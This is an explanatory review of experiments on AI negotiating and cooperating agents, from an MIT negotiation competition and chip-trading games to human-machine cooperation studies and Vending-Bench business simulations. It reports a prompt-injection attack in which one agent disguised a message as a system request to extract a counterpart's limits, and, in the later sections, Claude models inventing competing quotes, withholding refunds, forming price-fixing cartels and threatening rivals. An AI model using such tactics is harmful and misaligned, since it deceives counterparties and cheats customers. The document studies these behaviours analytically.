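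In the contract cases, the joint gain depended almost entirely on whether the agents reached a deal. An employment deal was worth about 4,300 points to the two sides together and a rental deal about 5,500, compared with 1,000 for no deal. The value of employment deals typically varied from the average by only about 2%, and that of rental deals by 5%. The agents that "created value" were mostly those that closed deals, so the competition provides little evidence about which style is best at finding clever trades between issues.

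Together, warmth and dominance explain at most about 1% of the variation in earnings between individual negotiations. A single negotiation either fails or succeeds, and a prompt's style can't reliably predict which. But the effect adds up over hundreds of negotiations. The 226 points in the rental case are slightly more than the standard deviation of the agents' average scores (208).

### Did warmth cause the extra deals?

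The entrants chose their own prompts, so warm and cold agents may have differed in other ways. An entrant who took the trouble to include advice on building rapport may also have written better advice on making offers. The agent Loser counts as cold, but its coldness isn't the main reason it did badly.

In the transcripts, warm agents asked more questions, gave thanks more often and used more positive language. These habits may be how warmth helps, since talks that included them were more likely to succeed. But an agent also has more to be thankful for when talks are going well, so the approaching deal may have caused some of the politeness.

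Warm agents may also have reached more deals by asking for less. To separate the effects of tone and concessions, researchers could give agents the same price limits and rules for making offers, then randomly vary how politely they speak, which the competition didn't do.

The worse terms don't prove that warm agents conceded more, either. In an invented example, a cold agent closes 60% of its negotiations, at an average of 2,900 points per deal. A warm agent closes the same deals on the same terms, and also closes another 10% that the cold agent doesn't, at 1,500 points each. The warm agent's average falls to 2,700 points, although it conceded nothing extra in the negotiations that the cold agent also closed.

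### What an extra deal is worth

The same invented agents show when a higher deal rate makes up for worse terms. With 500 points for failed talks, as in the competition, they earn:

- cold agent: 60% × 2,900 + 40% × 500 = 1,940
- warm agent: 70% × 2,700 + 30% × 500 = 2,040

The warm agent finishes 100 points ahead. If each agent's fallback were worth 1,500 points, both would average 2,340, because the rescued deals would then be worth no more than walking away. With a fallback above 1,500, the cold agent would win. It would also win with the original fallback if the warm agent's average deal were worth less than about 2,560 points.

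An agent's expected gain over its fallback is its deal rate multiplied by its average gain per deal. In the example, warmth raises the deal rate by a sixth and lowers the gain per deal by a twelfth, from 2,400 to 2,200, so the expected gain rises.

In the rental case, warmth gained far more points than it lost. The published figures imply that a prompt 50 points warmer went with a deal rate about 13 percentage points higher. The extra deals added about 280 points per negotiation, while worse terms took away fewer than 60. If nothing else changed, warmth would stop being an advantage only if ending without a deal were worth about 2,300 points, not far below the average deal of about 2,700.

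Jared Curhan, a co-author of the study, says in Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a party with poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side treats it badly. A large buyer dealing with a desperate supplier would then gain little by being polite.

Warmth also helps less when most talks succeed anyway. The early Gemini agents that Deng and colleagues tested traded about 92% of the time. Even if warmth had prevented every failure, it would have raised their number of deals by less than 9%, and modestly worse terms could cancel out that gain.

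### Who gains from a warm agent

Vaccaro and colleagues also estimated how an agent's style affected the other side. In the rental case, a prompt 50 points warmer was associated with about 228 more points for its own side and 325 more for the other. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, the warmer agent got about 88 points less and its counterpart about 84 more. Warmth therefore produced more deals, but within each deal it moved a small amount to the other side.

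Warmth here therefore differs from cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a pure optimiser would choose it to earn more. The other side would also benefit.

In the chair sale, 50 extra points of dominance were associated with $3 more for the dominant agent and $2.50 less for its counterpart. One owner could gain by making its agent more dominant, but if every owner did so, the gains and losses would nearly cancel out.

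The entrants seem to have drawn the wrong lesson from the first round. Warmth had helped agents in the table sale and dominance had not, yet the 157 people whose prompts the researchers tracked across both rounds made them less warm and more dominant on average. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may explain the change. The most profitable agents may therefore fail to spread, because owners who misjudge why an agent won, or who already believe that toughness works, can copy the wrong traits.

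### A friendly manner with a selfish goal

A prompt's warmth score measures how warm a manner the prompt asks for, not how much the agent cares about the other side (w). An agent can be charming at w = 0, as several of the best-known entries were, so these results don't show that agents do better by caring about the other side.

Vaccaro and colleagues print sample chair sales by three sellers, each facing a different buyer:

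| Seller | Warmth | Dominance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Art of the Deal | 0 | 100 | No deal, last asking price $140 |
| Therapist 2.0 | 95 | 85 | Sold for $126, with a cushion |
| Mr. Nice Guy | 95 | 20 | Sold for $80 |

The prompt for The Art of the Deal told the agent to lie, threaten and make personal attacks, because fairness didn't matter, "only winning". That could mean w = 0, or a negative w if beating the other side counted as a success in itself. In the sample, the agent mocked the buyer's offers but also let slip that the shop would pay it only $40. The buyer left to get a chair for $120 elsewhere. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from The Art of the Deal, so it struggled to claim value for itself.

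In this sale, though, the price alone was enough to end the talks. No buyer with a $120 alternative should pay $140, so a friendly seller asking the same price might have failed too.

Therapist 2.0 had an equally selfish goal. Its prompt described it as a therapist who wanted above all to build rapport, then instructed it to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It also instructed the agent to open with an extreme price, keep its own limit secret and make every counteroffer in its own favour, "even if it doesn't seem fair". In the sample, the buyer mentioned the $120 shop price in its first message and still paid the friendly seller $126. Unless the cushion was worth at least $6, the buyer would have done better at the shop. MIT Sloan reports that the agent was good at reaching deals, claiming value and leaving its counterparts satisfied.

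Even Mr. Nice Guy, which split the $80 equally in its sample sale, had some dubious instructions. Its prompt suggested offering a seller help in finding other customers instead of money for a table. It also told the agent to "sincerely act as though you're not thinking of your own gain".

The overall winner, NegoMate, owed much of its success to preparation. Its instructions were to seek the best possible outcome for its own side and deals that would benefit both. Before replying, it wrote out its goals, its limits, the other side's likely priorities and a plan for concessions, and it was told to keep this analysis hidden. It came first in points earned, second in counterpart satisfaction and third in joint value. In a sample chair sale, it set a minimum price of $100, although a shop would have paid only $40. It sold the chair for $100, keeping $60 of the $80 combined gain, and thanked the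 buyer for being flexible.

An agent with a positive w might produce the same overall pattern as the warm agents. In the chair sale, a seller's agent with w = 1 wouldn't care about the price, so it would close nearly every deal, but on poor terms. More deals on worse terms could therefore come from real concern for the other side, from selfish charm, or from both. Telling the agent the most the buyer would pay could help separate these explanations. A selfish agent would then raise its price, as Therapist 2.0 had instructions to do, whereas an agent with w above 1 would accept a lower price.

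The counterparts' satisfaction scores after a deal were almost the same whatever style they had faced, but these scores don't settle the question. They came from AI agents, and similar AI ratings correlated moderately (0.58) with those of human negotiators. People can also fail to notice a bad deal, as the employees with weaker agents did in Anthropic's office market.

Vaccaro and colleagues compare their results with those of Axelrod's tournaments, where "nice" programs did best. But Axelrod judged niceness by a program's moves, calling it nice if it never defected first. Therapist 2.0 used warm language but was prompted to exploit any information the other side gave away. Axelrod's programs also played repeated rounds, whereas agents in the MIT competition had no memory of earlier meetings, so a friendly agent couldn't build trust and a cheated one couldn't retaliate.

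One agent, Inject+Voss, did well by using prompt injection rather than charm or threats. It sent its counterpart a message disguised as a routine system request, which asked for the counterpart's next offers and its best and final one. The message falsely promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". In a sample sale, the buyer listed $100, $110 and $120, and the agent accepted $120, which left the buyer no better off than at the shop. The attack put Inject+Voss second in value claimed but in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which hurt its overall ranking. It worked on a small model from 2024 that had instructions to forget everything it knew about negotiation, so it may fail against stronger models.

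### Traders whose offers are often refused

In another experiment, aggressive bargaining appeared to do much better. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), Qian, Zhu and colleagues had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three, then ran the same games with software agents.

Three players trade chips in two, three or four colours, and each starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has a private value for each of the other colours, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players take turns proposing a swap, such as eight green chips for ten blue ones, and each gets three turns. The other two accept or refuse, and if both accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade. The players can't talk to each other. The human players received their gains in cash.

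The software players were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agent tracks how likely each possible set of values is for the other players. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, which is the gain multiplied by the chance that somebody accepts. After each response, it rules out any values that don't fit what it has seen.

Suppose the agent values blue chips at $0.80 and wants ten of them. It knows nothing yet about the others' values.

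| Offer for ten blue chips | Gain if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight green chips | $4.00 | 56% | $2.22 |
| Ten green chips | $3.00 | 69% | $2.07 |

The agent prefers the first offer, although it fails almost half the time. If the others refuse, the agent also learns that they both value blue chips at $0.40 or more, so it can make a better offer next time.

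The Bayesian groups captured 74–80% of the largest possible joint gain. Human and GPT-4o groups captured 54–69%, and Gemini groups 42–45%. The Bayesian agents usually asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused. People tended to swap equal numbers of chips. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes as many as five chips for one, and some of their offers would have lost them money.

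But green chips are worth the same to everyone, so paying more or fewer of them for a blue chip only moves value from one trader to the other. The joint gain rises when chips go to players who value them more, so aggressive pricing doesn't explain the Bayesian groups' success. The Bayesian agents were good at finding trades that raised the joint gain. In the terms of the tough–soft game, they were tough when making offers but soft as responders, accepting any offer that gave them a profit, however small.

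Every group contained only one kind of player, so the Bayesian agents never faced people who might refuse a profitable offer because it seemed unfair. When Qian and colleagues asked the human players about their strategies, 56 responses mentioned collaboration and 112 mentioned maximising profit. Neither correlated with how well the players did. The equal swaps are also weak evidence of fairness, since a player who values blue chips at $0.90 gains $0.40 each time it trades a green chip for a blue one.

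GPT-4o lost little by being generous in this setting, because its partners were copies of itself and equally generous. Against Bayesian agents, it would probably have given away much of its gain. Its readiness to trade also meant that it often traded early and missed better opportunities later, a problem the researchers call forced regret. In an example from the study, a player gives up nine red chips for a gain of $1.80 and then can't accept an offer worth $2.00, because it no longer has enough red chips.

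It's unclear whether this generosity came from concern for others. The prompts were adapted from instructions that paid players for their own gains, and an offer that loses money is a mistake for an agent seeking its own gains. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on helpful conversations may have taught the models to avoid friction. Both models are from 2024, and two somewhat newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, couldn't reliably propose valid trades.

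The two studies' findings on toughness can both be right because refusing an offer had different consequences in each. In the trading game, a refusal used up one of nine turns, and nobody could walk out or take offence at the other side's tone. In the MIT competition, a breakdown left both sides without a deal. A tough opening offer is therefore safer where the rules guarantee another chance to trade.

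### Instructions from real owners

Aggressive instructions made no clear difference in Anthropic's office market, where agents traded real goods on behalf of the people who owned them. This seems to conflict with the MIT results.

The size of the market explains part of the difference. In the MIT chair sale, a prompt 50 points more dominant changed the agreed price by about $4, or 5% of the $80 range. In the office market, where the median price was $12, a 5% change would be $0.60, which would be very hard to detect among a few hundred deals on very different items. The office result therefore doesn't rule out an effect as small as the one at MIT.

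The MIT organisers also told the model to drop what it knew about negotiation, which gave prompts more influence over its behaviour. Anthropic's agents probably kept more of the manner they had learned in training. If so, a Claude model told to lowball might still have sounded considerate, and "nice" and "tough" agents would have differed less than their owners intended.

Other evidence suggests that differences between owners can carry over to their agents through prompts. Qian and colleagues cite a study by Alex Imas and colleagues of an experimental marketplace in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated directly, although one might expect agents built on the same technology to make deals more alike.

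In Anthropic's market, the choice of model had a clearer effect than negotiating style. The stronger Claude model had an advantage of about a fifth of the median price, whether buying or selling. Everyone in the MIT competition used the same model, so the results couldn't show whether a friendly prompt would protect an owner whose agent is the weaker negotiator.

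## Experiments in which people play with cooperative machines

In most experiments described so far, an agent's partner was another program. People may feel guilty about cheating a partner, and they may treat a machine differently from a person. A cooperative agent could therefore lead people to cooperate, or they could exploit it.

The answer may depend on whose interests the agent serves. Suppose a delivery robot meets a cyclist on a narrow path. A robot that serves the cyclist always gives way. One that serves the pair (w = 1) gives way if this reduces their combined delay. One that serves its owner (w = 0) gives way only if that gets the parcel delivered sooner, for example by avoiding a stand-off.

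### A selfish algorithm that learned to talk

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) tested agents that serve their owner. They judged each algorithm by its own total payoff in repeated games and valued mutual cooperation only as a way to increase that payoff. They first compared 25 algorithms on the 144 types of two-player, two-move game. A version of tit-for-tat did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not consistently in other games. The algorithm S++ ranked first or second on all six performance measures, whether games lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds.

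S++ chooses from a set of ready-made strategies. Some offer a fair deal and punish a partner who departs from it, and others demand the larger share. It also keeps an aspiration level, the average payoff it expects to be able to get, and ignores any strategy that can't reach it. After following a strategy for m rounds, it updates the level:

new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff in those rounds

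where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose S++ aspires to 2.5 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, and its partner responds to its demands by defecting, which leaves both with 1. If λᵐ is 0.9, its aspiration falls to just under 2 after four updates. Mutual cooperation, which pays 2, is then good enough.

S++ cooperates when its partner resists. In Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to yield but both lose badly if neither does, S++ began by bullying a copy of itself and then settled on fair play. It kept bullying a weaker learning algorithm.

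S++ did less well with people. Together they reached the cooperative outcome, defined as the Nash bargaining solution, in under 30% of rounds. Pairs of people didn't cooperate consistently either.

Crandall and colleagues then added cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that are free to send. The new version, S#, uses stock phrases such as "Let's cooperate" to signal its current strategy, and factors in its partner's proposals when choosing the next one. In the final study, 66 volunteers played three repeated games without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Talk doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#, and S# was at least as effective a partner as a person. Pairs of S# programs did even better, cooperating as often without talk as pairs of people did with it.

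Much of that gap arose because many people broke promises or stopped cooperating once cooperation was established, which almost always lowered their own payoff. The researchers estimated that human pairs would have done nearly as well as S# pairs without these two habits. S# sent more threats and expressions of hate than people did, and less praise, so it succeeded without the warm manner that helped agents in the MIT negotiations.

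*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a follow-up study, reports that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't send messages. The study used a block-sharing game in which the best fair solution is riskier than a fair but wasteful one, so people have reason to want reassurance before trying the better solution.

### Trusting a machine and then cheating it

Many participants in Crandall and colleagues' experiments couldn't tell S# from a person. In a 2019 experiment by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, people cooperated much less when they knew their partner was a machine.

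Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, investigated why. They told each participant whether the other player was a person or an AI, and each participant played one game once, for money. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

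The researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to reason like a human, and its choices imitated those of real players. The study therefore tested how people treat a machine that behaves like a person, but it did not test the effect of giving the machine any particular objective.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
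|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The Trust game had 403 participants and the other games had just over 200 each. People cooperated less with the AI than with a person, even though they expected about as much cooperation from it, so mistrust doesn't explain the difference. Among those in the prisoner's dilemma who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with the AI. People also reported feeling guilty about exploiting a person but not about exploiting an AI.

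The stag hunt helps to distinguish selfishness from a wish to beat the machine. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperative partner finishes 50 points ahead of them but gets 50 points instead of 100. Few people did this, and the rate didn't differ significantly between human and AI partners. Most participants therefore seem to have cared little about the machine's payoff, rather than wanting to reduce it.

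The Trust game shows roughly how large the difference is. A second player who shares gives up 30 points so that the partner gets 70, which is worthwhile if the player values each of the partner's points at more than 3/7 of one of their own. If concern for the partner was the only motive for sharing, three-quarters of people gave another person's points at least that weight, but only a third gave it to the AI's.

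At those rates, trusting people would be a bad policy for a machine that serves its owner. If it let a person decide, it would earn 70 points 34% of the time, or about 24 on average, compared with a guaranteed 30 from ending the game. If people treated it as they treat each other, it would average about 53.

### Who receives the machine's points

People may be more willing to take points from a machine if they think no person loses as a result. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed more than 160 experiments and found that they differed drastically in what happened to the machine's payoff and what participants knew about it. In their own experiment with 1,198 people, participants showed much more concern for a machine partner, and reciprocated more, if they knew that a person would receive its payoff. They showed only weak concern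 when they had no information about the payoff.

A shopping or negotiating agent usually acts for a person or firm, so experiments that leave out this person or firm may exaggerate how badly people would treat such an agent. The agent's owner might reduce exploitation by making clear who bears its losses.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with the 604 Americans from the 2021 study, using the same games, the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. The Japanese participants cooperated with the AI as much as with people, and felt similarly about exploiting either. The researchers had predicted that they would exploit the AI as the Americans had, though possibly less. The Japanese experiments took place in mid-2021, before chatbots became widely used, so attitudes in either country may have changed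 since.

People don't always exploit a partner that cooperates unconditionally in repeated play. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, participants played with partners that followed pre-programmed strategies. The odds that a participant would cooperate were 2.5 times as high with a tit-for-tat partner, and 2.3 times as high with one that always cooperated, as with one that moved at random. These figures are adjusted for whether participants thought they were playing a bot or a person. A partner that always defected cut the odds by almost half.

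In groups, machines can take over work that people would otherwise do. *The art of compensation* describes an earlier experiment on a collective-risk dilemma, in which a group has to contribute enough to avert a shared loss. The researchers replaced three of the six people in each group with AI agents whose strategies had succeeded in previous games. The mixed groups averted the loss no more often than all-human groups, but the people in them earned more on average. This suggests people contributed less because the machines were contributing.

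### Fair, cooperative and selfish language models

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, compared objectives directly by giving GPT-4 one of three personas. The selfish agents were told to maximise their own payoff, which serves their owner, and the cooperative agents to maximise the joint outcome. The fair agents were told to balance their own interest and the collective interest, with slight priority for their own, and to dislike unequal results.

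The 1,152 participants were mostly university students in China. Each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every round, and exchanged two messages with each partner before choosing. In the main setting, participants knew whether their partners were people or "intelligent machines".

People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with cooperative agents, and least with selfish ones. The cooperative agents nearly always cooperated and kept their promises, but many participants agreed to cooperate with them and then defected. These findings also show that the Japanese result doesn't extend to everyone in East Asia.

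Fair agents sometimes broke promises. Human experts who read the agents' reasoning attributed most of these breaches to a dislike of risk or unequal results. Across all three personas, people cooperated most with agents that broke promises occasionally, and least with agents that broke them very often.

Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlations, which don't establish that breaking promises makes people cooperate. The personas differed in other ways, including what the agents wrote, and fair agents secured more agreements than either of the other types. The agents also reviewed past outcomes before choosing, so people's behaviour may have influenced how often the agents broke promises.

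The researchers suggest that people reciprocate when a partner is willing to cooperate but doesn't do so unconditionally. Fear of retaliation is an unlikely explanation, because participants knew they would meet a new partner each time. Participants' beliefs about one another also seem important. Those paired with fair agents gave the highest estimates of how often other participants cooperated, and across participants these estimates were the strongest predictor of a person's own cooperation. However, participants gave their estimates after playing, so their own choices could have influenced them.

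### When both players want the same score

Players who receive the same reward can't exploit each other, but they can still fail to cooperate. In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and a score, which rises when they deliver soup. Raising w wouldn't help them cooperate, because they already have the same goal, as did the two models that pulled over to different sides for an ambulance.

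If an agent has trained only with copies of itself, and they all leave onions at the left end of a counter, it may never have learned what to do when a person waits at the right end and fails to collect them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced a simplified version of Overcooked to test for this problem. Agents trained without human data did very well with copies of themselves but far worse with a program that imitated a human player.

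Training with varied partners helps agents cooperate with people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained a set of agents separately and saved copies of each at several stages. They then trained a new agent to play well with all the copies. The early copies had not yet learned to cook well, so the new agent also learned to play with unskilled partners. It scored higher with people than agents trained in the usual ways, including one trained with an imitation of human players. People also preferred it as a partner.

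Separately trained agents may still adopt similar habits. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method, CoMeDi, that deliberately produces partners whose habits don't fit together. Rewarding agents for playing badly with one another could teach them to sabotage the game whenever they recognise an outsider, so the method includes a safeguard against this. In a study with people, only the CoMeDi agent beat 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner, though the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.045). *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) continues this line of work by using a generative model to create training partners based on simulated players, recordings of people, or both.

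A shared score can also differ from what the human partner wants. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), onion soup earns points faster, but a person dislikes onions and starts a tomato soup. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method spoils the person's plan. The agent is acting in the pair's interests as the score defines them, but a helpful assistant would make tomato soup. The paper's remedy is to train the agent with partners that have such preferences, even if those preferences lower the score.

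### An allocator that people learned to work with

A machine can also manage a resource that people share. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an allocator, which had no payoff of its own, to maximise the total amount that four human players kept over the whole game.

The game starts with a pool of 200 units. In each round, the allocator divides some or all of the pool among the players, who each decide how much to return. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200. If the allocator hands out everything, the players have to return 71% to refill the pool and can keep about 57 units each round. If they keep everything in the first round, they get 200 units and the game ends.

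The researchers recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate them. They then trained the allocator on these virtual players and tested it on new groups of people. They compared it with three rules, which gave equal shares, shares in proportion to what each player had last returned, and an even mixture of the two.

Equal shares reward free-riding, because a player who returns one unit gets back only 0.35 in the next round. Proportional shares discourage this, but a player who returns nothing even once receives nothing from then on, and so can never contribute again. The table shows the results for 40 groups under each rule. The Gini coefficient measures inequality in what players kept, where 0 means everyone kept the same amount.

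| Rule | Lasted 40 rounds with at least one player | Lasted 40 rounds with all four | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixture | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional shares | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned allocator | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

Players kept about 150% more in total under the learned allocator than under proportional shares, the best of the other rules. Equal shares produced little inequality mainly because most games collapsed and nobody kept much.

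The allocator usually cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full. An earlier version of the paper, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), sets out a simpler rule that the researchers based on this behaviour. The allocator divides a fraction (pool ÷ 200)²² of the money equally and the rest in proportion to past returns. The equal part is 10% when the pool is nine-tenths full and 100% when it is full.

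The simple rule did about as well as the learned allocator and produced less inequality. A retrained allocator later achieved a higher total than the simple rule, but again with more inequality. Players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. Members of a group may therefore prefer an allocator that does not maximise their total income.

Unlike the agents in the other experiments, this allocator controlled all the money, so it could be generous without being easy to exploit. People also didn't learn to exploit it with practice. When new groups played three games in a row, the total they kept rose from the first game to the third under the retrained allocator but fell under proportional shares.

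## Simulated businesses told to maximise profit

Koster and colleagues' allocator had no payoff of its own and nobody to bargain with. An agent that runs a shop has an owner who wants a profit, and it deals with suppliers, customers and rivals whose losses can add to that profit. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, simulates such a shop in *Vending-Bench 2* and tells the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. That goal gives no weight to anyone else (w = 0), so the simulation shows how far habits from training restrain an agent given a purely selfish instruction.

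### One machine, or several at one site

In Vending-Bench 2, a single agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, sets prices, restocks the machine and pays a daily fee. Its score is its final balance, usually averaged over five runs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI benchmarks, says on its *Vending-Bench 2* page that suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries may arrive late or never, and customers may want refunds. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, one run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

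Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, each with its own vending machine. They can email one another, trade goods and send money. Each agent is still scored on its own balance, but this score can't be compared with one from the solo test, because rivals take sales and vary in strength.

Arena customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so the agents have reason both to undercut each other and to agree not to. Suppose two machines sell the same water to 100 customers a day, and each bottle costs them $1. At an agreed price of $3, each sells 50 bottles and makes $100 in profit. If one drops its price to $2.90, it sells all 100 and makes $190, while the other makes nothing. If a price war then takes both down to $1.10, each makes $5 a day.

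Cheating therefore gains an agent $90 once and loses it $95 on every later day. An agent that only maximises profit should keep the agreement for most of the year but break it on the last day, because the agents know how long the simulation lasts. Customers pay $1.90 more per bottle while the agreement holds.

### Opus 4.6 and 4.7

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in five solo runs in February 2026, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Some of Opus 4.6's methods were dishonest. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, quotes examples from the Andon Labs post on these runs. Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount after telling a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it also bought from others. When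 negotiating for crisps, it cited competing quotes that did not appear in the simulation's data. It also withheld refunds and, in its end-of-year review, counted this as a success that had "saved hundreds of dollars".

These tricks may not explain much of the profit. Hundreds of dollars is a small part of an $8,000 balance, and Opus 4.6 placed only one more order with the supplier that gave it the discount.

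In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism adds that the model directed rivals to expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to rivals desperate for stock. None of this requires a negative w. When customers buy the cheapest drink, an agent that raises its rivals' costs wins sales from them, so a pure optimiser has enough reason to do it.

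Opus 4.7, the next version, also invented quotes and paid no refunds. It averaged $10,937 in the solo test.

### The training that Anthropic removed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published with the model in May, reports that some of Opus 4.7's training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. This training covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, which try to cheat or manipulate the model. Anthropic removed it for Opus 4.8, which did not repeat Opus 4.7's misconduct in Vending-Bench but made less money. Anthropic attributes the drop to weaker negotiating and greater susceptibility to scammers.

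This is the closest thing to a test of the training objective among commercial models, because the developer changed the training while the simulation and the goal in the prompt stayed the same. The explanation is also plausible, since an agent that learns by trial and error among others that cheat earns reward for any tactic that works, including bluffing. Piche and colleagues' selfish agents also learned their false claim about scissors and rock by trial and error.

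But the system card does not report a comparison between two copies of Opus 4.8 that differed only in this training. Opus 4.8 also became more honest in unrelated work, and was much less likely than earlier models to leave flaws in code unreported. Either the business training had made Opus 4.7 less honest in general, or other changes also made Opus 4.8 more honest.

Anthropic also did not report giving the model a positive w. It removed training that rewarded unscrupulous dealing, which is different from rewarding concern for suppliers, and the prompt still asked only for profit.

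Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices and divided up markets with rivals, though less often than its predecessors. Anthropic's account could leave the impression that all the misconduct had stopped. In one run, Opus 4.8 accepted a price agreement, raised its main drink prices by about 34% and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also often threatened rivals with a price war if they didn't keep to agreed prices.

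The two accounts mostly cover different tests. Anthropic described Vending-Bench 2, where the agent has no rivals to collude with, while Andon Labs also covered the Arena. Both found that the deception had stopped. Opus 4.8 did not lie about refunds or use its control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, as Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had done.

### Why Opus 4.8 earned less

The title of the Andon Labs post continues "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", which suggests that honesty reduced profits. In Anthropic's solo results, the size of the loss depended considerably on a setting that controls how long the models reason before acting.

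| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | $7,945 |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | $2,184 |

At the lower setting, Opus 4.8 nearly doubled its balance and the gap shrank by almost three-quarters. Andon Labs suspects that the model's memory was the problem. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent reaches the limit, the software compacts older text and the agent can lose details. On Max, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7 and went through more than twice as many compactions. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept overlapping notes under names such as "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE".

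An agent that keeps losing track of its business will earn less, no matter how honest it is. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because testing it directly would require giving the agent more memory while changing nothing else.

The $2,184 gap at High effort is also uncertain. On the Andon Labs leaderboard, Opus 4.7's average at Max has a margin of error of about $1,200. If both averages at High had similar margins, the difference between them would have a margin of about $1,700, so chance could account for much of the gap.

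Hostile partners still caused substantial losses. Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. If that run was one of five that were scored, the payment alone lowered the average by more than $1,800.

Opus 4.8 also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. If a drink sells for $2, paying $1.50 for it instead of $0.75 cuts the profit from $1.25 to $0.50. Honesty may have contributed to the higher prices, since Opus 4.7 backed up its haggling with invented quotes. But an honest buyer can collect real quotes and walk away from a bad offer.

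The other failures had little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it charged much more for a Coke than its competitors did and refused to lower the price even after sales stopped.

Much of the loss therefore came from being easy to exploit and managing the business poorly, neither of which results from treating others well. *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, an online commentary, argues that if the business training is removed for the sake of honesty, the model doesn't learn to deal with adversaries. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills while keeping the model's behaviour ethical. A good way to test that approach would be to train copies of one model with the old business training, with none, and with business training that penalises lying, then run all three at the same reasoning effort.

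### Fable 5 and the return of cartels

Less than two weeks after Opus 4.8, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 showed some of the older behaviour again. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less. The model also planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Opus 4.8's behaviour in the Arena therefore depended partly on which models it played against, and it would have appeared better behaved if no rival had suggested a cartel.

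In another business simulation that the company runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but even per email it wrote about coordination at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate.

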